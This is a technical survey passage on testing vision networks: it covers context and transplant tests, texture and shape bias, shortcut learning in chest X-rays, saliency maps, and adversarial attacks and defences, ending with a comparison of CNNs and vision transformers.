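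Image generators can now add objects to real scenes without visible seams. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used one to paint objects at random places on the road, then tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes. The misses formed clusters, and objects the detector missed in one place were easy for it to find elsewhere in the same scene. The clusters remained when every generated object was a robot, so location seemed to matter more than the type of object.

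### Transplanted objects

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. A leading detector of the time missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at another. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it did not touch. The detector stopped reporting a cup and a book, and changed a chair's label to "couch".

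The procedure is easy to automate. A program picks two random images from a labelled collection, copies an object from one along its outline, and pastes it into the other at positions ten pixels apart, making a new test image each time, or about a thousand per pair. It then compares the detections of the original objects with and without the pasted object.

In a denser scan of 29 images, the researchers counted a position as affected if the average overlap between the old and new boxes fell below 0.5. This happened at 20.6% of positions. In most of these cases, the pasted object had simply covered something. At positions where it covered nothing, the figure was 4.5%. This is much less dramatic than the elephant pictures, but an object can still alter the detection of an untouched object elsewhere in the scene.

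The researchers suggest several mechanisms besides the loss of information in pooling. One is interference between features. Each unit deep in a CNN has a receptive field much larger than the object, so the surroundings affect the label. In one of their images, the network labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box did not change the label. Blacking out the non-cat pixels inside the box as well changed it to "cat", and then adding random noise outside the box changed it to "dog".

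Another mechanism is the processing after the network. Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes for one object and delete all but the most confident. If the pasted object hides the most confident box, a box that would have been deleted survives and may cause a neighbouring box to be deleted, so the effect can spread across the image.

A failure in a transplant test is weak evidence that position itself caused the error, because the pasted outline has unnaturally sharp edges and the object may rarely appear in such a scene, like an elephant in a living room. The researchers partly addressed the second problem by duplicating objects within the same photograph, which produced similar errors. Comparing the same pasted object across positions also helps, because the cut edges and the unusual combination of objects stay much the same.

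*ContextShift* (2026) separates the factors more carefully by moving, rotating, shrinking and enlarging objects in controlled steps. Moving them did the least damage, with detectors reporting 9.3% fewer objects per image. Shrinking them more than doubled the number of misses. In both cases the detectors mostly missed objects rather than reporting wrong ones. A position test should therefore keep the object's size constant, or testers may blame location for an error caused by size. On a road the two change together, since a distant pedestrian is small and close to the horizon, so testers need to vary each separately to find out which one causes the error.

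## Local features, texture and misleading cues

A CNN can label a photograph correctly while ignoring how the parts of the object fit together. Its early filters see only small patches, and the pooling near the end adds up responses without regard to where they came from. In the extreme case, a network scores each of an image's N patches separately for a class c and takes the average:

score(c) = (s_c(p_1) + s_c(p_2) + … + s_c(p_N)) / N

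Shuffling those patches only changes the order of the terms, so a scrambled image of a cat gets the same "cat" score as an intact one.

BagNet, the network with the small receptive field from the padding experiments, comes close to this. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compares three versions of BagNet with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy that replaces the textures of each photograph with the style of a random painting. The figures are top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

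| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel receptive field | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |

A square nine pixels wide might hold a bit of fur or part of a wheel rim, yet squares of that size are enough for 70% accuracy on a task with 1,000 classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 can also use larger arrangements, since it reaches 79% on the stylized images. Training on ImageNet rarely requires it to, because local evidence is usually enough.

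### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues argued that the local evidence CNNs prefer is texture. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. A style-transfer program then combined the shape from one picture with the texture from another, producing 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. The measure was

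shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s counts the answers that match the shape and n_t those that match the texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 81% for shape bias, so the preference for texture depended heavily on the training images. The retrained network was also more accurate on images with most kinds of distortion, though not blur. Even so, "CNNs are biased towards texture" became a standard description of the architecture.

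The shape-bias formula ignores every image for which the answer matched neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape and 2% texture accuracy therefore gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledged that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes or textures, agreement between their answers was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. CNNs that could choose any ImageNet label named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%.

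### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues raise three objections to the design of the experiment. The transferred "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches it may not be due to texture. It covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence over the whole image receives far more evidence of texture than of shape. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose shape.

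Burgert and colleagues distinguish between the cue a network follows when two cues conflict and the cue it needs to classify an ordinary photograph. The second matters more for safety, since real pedestrians rarely have the texture of something else. To measure it, they remove one cue at a time, using two methods for each, and record how much accuracy remains.

| Cue removed | First method | Second method |
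|---|---|---|
| Shape | Patch shuffle: cut the image into a grid of squares and mix them up | Patch rotation: turn each square in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter: smooth surfaces but keep strong edges | Gaussian blur: smooth everything |
| Colour | Convert to greyscale | Swap the colour channels |

The comparison with people used 800 photographs from 16 categories. A 3×3 shuffle removed global shape (the overall outline), and a 6×6 shuffle also removed local shape (the form of the parts). The bilateral filter removed texture, and greyscale removed colour. Twenty participants saw each photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of written category names or clicked "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

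| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (a ViT trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

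The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Training the same architecture for longer, with more varied image alterations, raised the 28% to 62%, about the same as a ViT, so convolution alone cannot be the cause of the large drop. EfficientNet also had modern training but kept only 24%, so such training doesn't guarantee the improvement.

Part of the loss comes from the grid of false edges that shuffling creates. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing the grid lines from an 8×8 shuffle onto intact photographs. The lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, and the full shuffle reduced it to 7%, so roughly half of the loss was due to the lines. ConvNeXtV2 was much less sensitive to the lines, with an accuracy of 91% for the lines alone and 35% for the full shuffle. The 28% figure also depends on the scoring rule, which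 counts an answer only if the network gave its category a probability above one half. Counting the top answer instead gives 36%.

### Texture or local shape?

Comparing the columns of that table assumes that each alteration removes a similar amount of useful information. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture in their test images, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The networks may have lost more accuracy under the shuffle simply because it removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

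Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise the damage. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an alteration is then

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

which is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before and rises as they blur together. They removed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with a smooth warping of the image, at many strengths, and compared the two at equal SDI. All five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking and supports the older claim about texture.

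The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues used different alterations as well as matching their strength. Warping creates no false edges. Blur removes some shape along with the texture (in the earlier measurements, it preserved 66% of the shape, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter), so it would also hurt a network that depends on small contours.

Kim and colleagues built 6,000 images that each contain one clearly recognisable cue, either a shape or a texture. For each cue, they averaged 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of labels. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these images, almost exactly balanced between shape and texture, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

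The dispute is partly about terminology, since "texture" and "local shape" both describe fine detail. A ResNet-50 with basic training relies on fine detail much more than people do, though changing the training can change how much. It is still unclear whether surface patterns or small contours matter most. Testers can run both blur and shuffle tests on their network without resolving this question.

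A rising shape-bias score is not reliable evidence that a network has improved. When Kim and colleagues lowered the numerical precision of ResNets, the networks' shape-bias scores on the cue-conflict test rose while their accuracy fell. Kim and colleagues' own measure showed that the networks were getting worse at using both shape and texture. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also note in *Suppress and Diversify* that several assumptions linking such biases to robustness failed in large evaluations.

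The cues that networks rely on also differ between applications. Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on five medical datasets and five datasets of aerial and satellite images. The medical networks depended most on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. A test plan for a skin-lesion classifier should therefore examine colour first, and a plan designed for everyday photographs would probably miss the classifier's main weakness. The networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did. This is often appropriate, because a field of crops has a characteristic texture and no fixed outline.

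### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A cue can be easy to detect and strongly predictive in the training data, yet have nothing to do with the task. Chest X-rays contain many such shortcuts, including the metal letters that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. The records listed pneumonia for 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. A CNN trained to identify which hospital system an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images.

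In a pool of images from those two hospitals, knowing which hospital an image came from is almost enough to identify the pneumonia cases. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia, with ties counting half. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore orders 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of these pairs correctly. Another 25% are ties, which brings the AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

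Their pneumonia network, trained on both hospitals, reached 0.931 on the pooled test. It scored 0.805 and 0.733 on each hospital's images separately, no better than networks trained on that hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750). So the apparent gain from pooling came from the network distinguishing between the hospitals.

The hospitals differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so the researchers also built five artificial training groups. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

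| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better in the usual test but tended to do worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network used a shortcut.

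Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a CNN distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. By looking through the images, the researchers discovered only later that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its pictures with black and white reversed.

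Many developers of COVID-19 detectors took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up with 408 positive X-rays, many cropped from scientific papers, and more than 100,000 negative ones from the NIH. The network lost half its predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. A network trained on the Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from the same region, had a similar loss when tested on the first dataset. Simpler models generalised no better.

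Shortcuts come more from the data than from convolution. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines the same fault in vision transformers that use hospital codes stamped on X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no architecture was consistently robust.

### Changing the suspected cue

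An ordinary test set often contains the same shortcut as the training set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that average accuracy then stays high throughout development, even when the network has learned only the shortcut. Detecting the problem requires images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the true label.

The most direct way to test whether a network relies on a cue is to edit that cue and leave everything else alone. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had much smaller effects. This control is essential because any pasted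 patch disturbs a CNN somewhat. They used only one pair of images, so a product test should repeat the experiment on many.

Image generators let testers edit the disease as well as the marker. *RoentMod* (2025) adds one abnormality to a normal X-ray and checks whether the predictions for other abnormalities change. These predictions changed in every network tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Some of these links may reflect conditions that do occur together. A generator can also add more than the tester asked for, so a radiologist should inspect a sample of the edited images.

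### Swapping backgrounds and masking objects

In photographs, the misleading cue most often suspected is the background. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites Waterbirds as a classic example, a dataset in which the type of bird correlates with the type of background. In a background-swap test, the tester cuts out each object and pastes it onto new backgrounds, some typical of its own class and some typical of other classes. If the predicted label changes to match the background, the network has learned to rely on the scene. Both versions have cut edges, so the difference between their results measures the effect of the background.

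Masking hides the object and keeps the rest of the image. If a network still classifies an image as "cow" when a grey box covers the cow, it is probably relying on the meadow. The box should be a plain rectangle, since a mask that follows the cow's outline reveals its shape. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the image shows how much the box itself affects the network's output. With 16 equally common classes, random guessing is correct about 6% of the time, so accuracy well above that on masked images suggests that the network is using a shortcut.

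On X-rays, the equivalent is to mask the lungs. Covering only the markers would not be enough. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from and divided its last feature map into 49 regions. On average, 36 of these regions identified an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Masking also cannot remove differences in image processing or compression, which can affect the whole image.

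A detector that ignored context would probably make more errors on average, because a blurred shape on a cycle path is more likely to be a cyclist than the same shape on a roof. But a network that relies too heavily on context can be dangerous, because it may miss objects in unusual places, such as a cyclist on a motorway. The pass mark for these tests should therefore depend on which unusual combinations of object and context could occur in use and how serious a miss would be.

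### Scoring subgroups separately

Subgroup scoring needs no edited images, only a record of which test images contain the suspected cue. If a share w_g of the images belongs to group g and the network's accuracy there is a_g, then

overall accuracy = Σ_g w_g · a_g

If 5% of test images show an object outside its usual setting, a model that is 60% accurate on those images and 98% accurate on the rest still has an overall accuracy of 96.1%. Reporting the lowest group accuracy a_g alongside the average shows the weakness.

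Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, so many positive images show patients whose doctors have already found the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a CNN trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. The patients without drains are the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing at another hospital might not reveal this fault, because doctors use drains there too.

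DeGrave and colleagues give the same warning about patient sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. CNNs could recognise both at new hospitals, so a network that used them as shortcuts might pass an external test.

Subgroup scoring only works for subgroups that someone has thought of and labelled. Rare subgroups also tend to have few test images. With 20 images of cyclists at dusk, one extra error changes the score by five percentage points, so a tester may need to collect more images before the comparison is reliable.

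### What saliency maps can show

A saliency map colours each pixel by its influence on the answer and can suggest cues that nobody had thought of. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which starts from a reference image x′, changes it gradually into the real image x, and adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel i along the way:

φ_i = average over x′ and α of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

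Here f is the network's output, and α runs from 0 (the reference) to 1 (the real image). A pixel gets a high value if it differs from the reference and the output is sensitive to it. The maps often highlighted the markers, the image edges and the shoulders, none of which is a sign of COVID-19. The researchers treated these as possible cues and tested them by editing the images, as with the marker swap. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold.

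A heatmap that highlights the lungs is weak evidence that a network is sound. It shows which pixels influenced the output but not why, and the reason could be disease or the grain of a particular scanner. Zech and colleagues call heatmaps inexact for this purpose. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* points out that heatmaps also don't show which parts of the network carry the shortcut, or whether removing those parts would help.

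People cannot see some shortcuts even when a map marks their location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* follows earlier work by the same researchers, which found that networks diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans used sex and race as cues. Looking at the scans would not have revealed this, so the researchers compared the diagnostic networks' maps with maps from networks trained to predict sex or race.

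*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tries to automate the inspection. It uses a sparse autoencoder to separate a network's internal activity into individual features. An AI model then examines a set of X-rays, with the patches that most activate one feature marked, and rates from 0 to 10 how clearly that feature is a misleading cue, such as a drain, an electrode or printed text. The method can screen many more features than a radiologist could, but the AI model has little to recognise when a cue is spread thinly across the whole image. A high rating also doesn't establish that the feature affects the diagnosis, which requires editing the image and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

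## Small adversarial changes to pixels

Swapping a marker or a background tests a cue that somebody has already thought of. An attacker with a copy of the network doesn't need to guess a cue, and can calculate which pixel changes would most increase the network's error. An image altered on purpose to make the network give a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see.

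### The worst change within a budget

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss. For an image x with correct label y and a network with weights θ, the attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

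The limit ε is the perturbation budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the attacker can change each colour value of each pixel by at most four of its 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ0 budget limits how many values may change.

Solving this exactly takes too long for a large network, so most attacks follow the gradient ∇_x L, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, describe the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as the most basic attack of this kind. It takes a single step:

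x̃ = x + ε · sgn(∇_x L)

Here sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, so every value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

The gradient is only accurate close to the original image, and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size r and recalculates the gradient after each:

x^(s+1) = Proj_ε( x^(s) + r · sgn(∇_x L) )

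Proj_ε moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest edge. With a budget of four brightness steps and r equal to two, a value of 100 might go to 102 and then 104, and would stay there even if the gradient still pointed upwards. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and testers often repeat it from several starting points. To attack an object detector, they can replace the loss with another quantity, such as the confidence of every "pedestrian" box, and reduce it.

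### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a network simply multiplied each pixel value by a weight and added up the products. The gradient of this score is the list of weights, so the sign step changes the score by

ε · (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|)

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, this multiplies the odds by about 365. Changing each value by 4/255 moves the score by 23.6.

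Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If every weight has size 0.01 and each of the 150,528 input values goes up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The score typically changes by √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015, which is 388 times less than if every change pushed the score in the same direction. A network can therefore be steady under sensor noise and still fail under a calculated change of the same size.

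A CNN with ReLUs is nonlinear overall but linear within small regions, so the same accumulation happens near any given image. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) studies a general measure of this sensitivity, the Lipschitz constant. It is the smallest K for which the output never changes by more than K times the size of the input change. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on the constant for the whole network, so ten layers that can each double a change could together enlarge it up to 1,024 times.

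### What an attack can establish

Let F be the share of images for which some change within the budget produces a wrong answer. F is the highest failure rate that changes within the budget can cause, whether deliberate or accidental. An attack test gives a lower bound on F, because each success proves that an image can fail, while an unsuccessful attack may only mean that the search missed a change that works. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness and formal proofs as giving a lower bound. If an attack test reports a robust accuracy of 60%, at least 40% of the images can be made to fail, and a better attack can only lower the 60%.

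A weak attack can make a network seem much more robust than it is. In *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Podder and Ghosh attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with several methods. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, left accuracy at 97.7%, so a test using only that attack would have suggested that the network was nearly immune. Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduced accuracy to 1.35%. Carlini–Wagner is normally a strong attack, so its settings were probably at fault.

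Gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient, causes a similar mistake. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the network receives it. A tiny change to the input usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change may still change the predicted label. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, checked for masking with an attack that replaces steps like this rounding with a usable approximation when calculating the gradient.

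Masking can also be accidental. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes transformers whose gradients vanished during training because some numbers became too small for the computer to represent. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates the search for masking and detected it in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it, an encouraging result from a small sample.

### Attack suites and adaptive attacks

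To avoid relying on one attack and one set of hand-picked settings, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety:

- Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- Targeted Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong labels and uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores.
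- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the nearest image that gets a different label.
- Square Attack changes square blocks of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so masking does not stop it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because two attacks that each succeed on 30% of images may succeed on different ones, and together they could succeed on 60%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies the same rule to its own set of attacks.

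Developers can tune a defence until it passes a fixed suite of attacks, without making the network much harder to fool. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Researchers have broken several apparently robust defences this way, including some whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is a fixed suite. Its maintainers therefore invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a suspicious result.

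Some checks on an attack need no special expertise. If doubling the number of steps lowers the model's accuracy further, the original attack stopped too early. When the allowed pixel changes are very large, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the whole image. If an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, the gradients are probably misleading.

### Adversarial training and its price

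The most widely studied defence is to train on attacked images. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, write the aim as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. At each training step, the program attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights so that the attacked images get their correct labels. This slows training because each attack step needs another pass through the network.

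Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the RobustBench results in July 2026. The leading entries were as follows, with accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and budget | Most robust network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, a CNN | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, a transformer | 78.80 | 62.12 |

On ImageNet, the best-defended network misclassifies at least 38% of photographs under attack. It misclassifies 21% without an attack, so the attack adds about 17 percentage points. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

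Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Bunzel compared 30 defended ImageNet networks with undefended ones of the same architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points. Only one defended network was more accurate, by 0.39 points. The true loss may be larger, because many of the undefended networks were trained with older methods that developers have since improved. For a product that reads mostly unattacked images, 8.5 points is a large loss, and a safety team would have to show that the threat justifies it.

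Robustness within a budget also doesn't mean that a network sorts images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network's label matched the human choice about half the time, largely because every choice had to match exactly one of the two networks, which fixed their average at 50%. The labels from 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, matched human choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusual, but the gap suggests that adversarial training mostly protects a network against small changes to familiar photographs.

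### Why one budget is not enough

Suppose network A fails on every image when an attacker can change pixels by 5/255, but on none with smaller changes. Network B fails on half of its images at 1/255 and on the rest only at 12/255. At a budget of 4/255, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. At 8/255, A scores zero and B still scores 50%. The ranking on a leaderboard with a single budget would therefore depend on which budget its organisers chose.

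Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend reporting the whole curve instead:

ρ(ε) = share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than ε

They estimate it with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that alters the label and so cover every budget in one run. When they varied the budget, all ten ImageNet networks they compared moved at least two places in the ranking. Their suites of attacks also matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences in their final test, so the leaderboard's figures are probably still somewhat optimistic.

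Accuracy under attack can fall steeply as the allowed pixel change grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CNN, PreActResNet-18, with PGD-based training on CIFAR-10, had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. Scionis and colleagues point out that a network can resist faint changes spread over the whole image but be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels.

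### What convolution contributes

The arithmetic about small changes applies to any model with many inputs and a score that adds up their effects, whether or not the model uses convolution. The digit classifier that Podder and Ghosh describe for their FGSM test had no convolutional layers, and the attack still cut its accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits.

Convolution influences which changes work best. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the most effective change for the edge filter (−1, 1) is to raise and lower neighbouring pixels alternately. This produces responses of 2ε and −2ε, while a uniform change produces none. Small filters can be very sensitive to such high spatial frequencies. Because a layer applies the same filter everywhere, the attacker can also repeat the pattern across the image, and later pooling will add up the responses.

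Weight sharing may also help one perturbation work on many images. If the score is linear, the best perturbation depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, but the early filters don't, so a perturbation calculated for one image can still have some effect on others. Meyers and colleagues tested an extreme version, a single patch calculated from 100 images, which often caused misclassification regardless of the image beneath it. An attacker can reuse such a pattern without recalculating it for each camera frame.

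### The comparison with vision transformers

Bai and colleagues showed that several researchers had relied on unfair comparisons when they reported that the new vision transformers were much more robust than CNNs. One common comparison was between a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights and a ViT-B with 86 million, and the networks also differed in training data, training length and image augmentation.

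A repeat of the comparison used ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, both trained for 100 epochs. Their accuracy on unaltered images was almost identical, at 76.9% and 76.8%. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, the transformer was slightly more accurate (22.1% against 17.8%). When the limit was 4/255, both models' accuracy was zero.

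Adversarial training initially seemed to favour the transformer again, but the remaining difference came mostly from the activation function. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, while transformers use a smooth alternative called GELU. Switching ResNet-50 to GELU, with no other change, raised its robust accuracy by nine percentage points and closed the gap. The table adds two larger networks of nearly equal size that Reznik and colleagues compared on 1,000 images. All figures are percentages for adversarially trained networks.

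| Network | Type | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | CNN | 66.8 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | CNN | 67.4 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 66.5 | 35.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Swin-L's two-point lead is small enough to be chance with 1,000 images. Reznik and colleagues also list a ResNet-101 at 42.2% and a ViT-B/16 at 49.7%, but this is another unfair comparison, because the ResNet had half as many weights and a shorter, simpler training schedule. Size and training explain far more of the variation in these figures than the choice between convolution and attention.

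The two families seem to fail on different images. Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 images that two networks had both classified correctly, made adversarial versions for one network, and counted how many also fooled the other. Examples made for BiT, a large pretrained CNN, fooled a ViT 6 to 16% of the time, depending on the dataset, while examples made for the ViT fooled BiT 34 to 48% of the time. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) offers a partial explanation for the asymmetry: transformers rely less on high-frequency patterns, so changes made for a CNN may affect them less. Mondal and Jagtap add that transformers have their own weakness to slight displacements of an image's broad, low-frequency components.

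Poor transfer evidently depends on pretraining and scale as well as attention. Mahmood and colleagues also found low transfer between BiT and ordinary ResNets, although both are CNNs, and on ImageNet even between two sizes of BiT (25 to 28%).

Adversarial changes transfer poorly between CNNs and transformers, so running one of each together is a possible defence. Mahmood and colleagues found that this worked well against a black-box attacker, who can only submit images and see the outputs, or build a substitute network to practise on. It failed against a white-box attacker, who has both networks' weights and can combine their gradients to find changes that fool both. The defence therefore depends on keeping the weights secret, which is hard to guarantee for software in a car that anyone can buy.

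### ResNets against safety standards

Meyers and colleagues asked whether any of this comes close to the reliability that engineers demand of brakes or aircraft controls. They ran hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences on a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a simpler network for handwritten digits. The defences included adding noise to the training images, reducing the precision of the input and rounding the output. Each attack had 100 images and ten iterations. The researchers then calculated

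failure rate = wrong answers / total computing time in seconds

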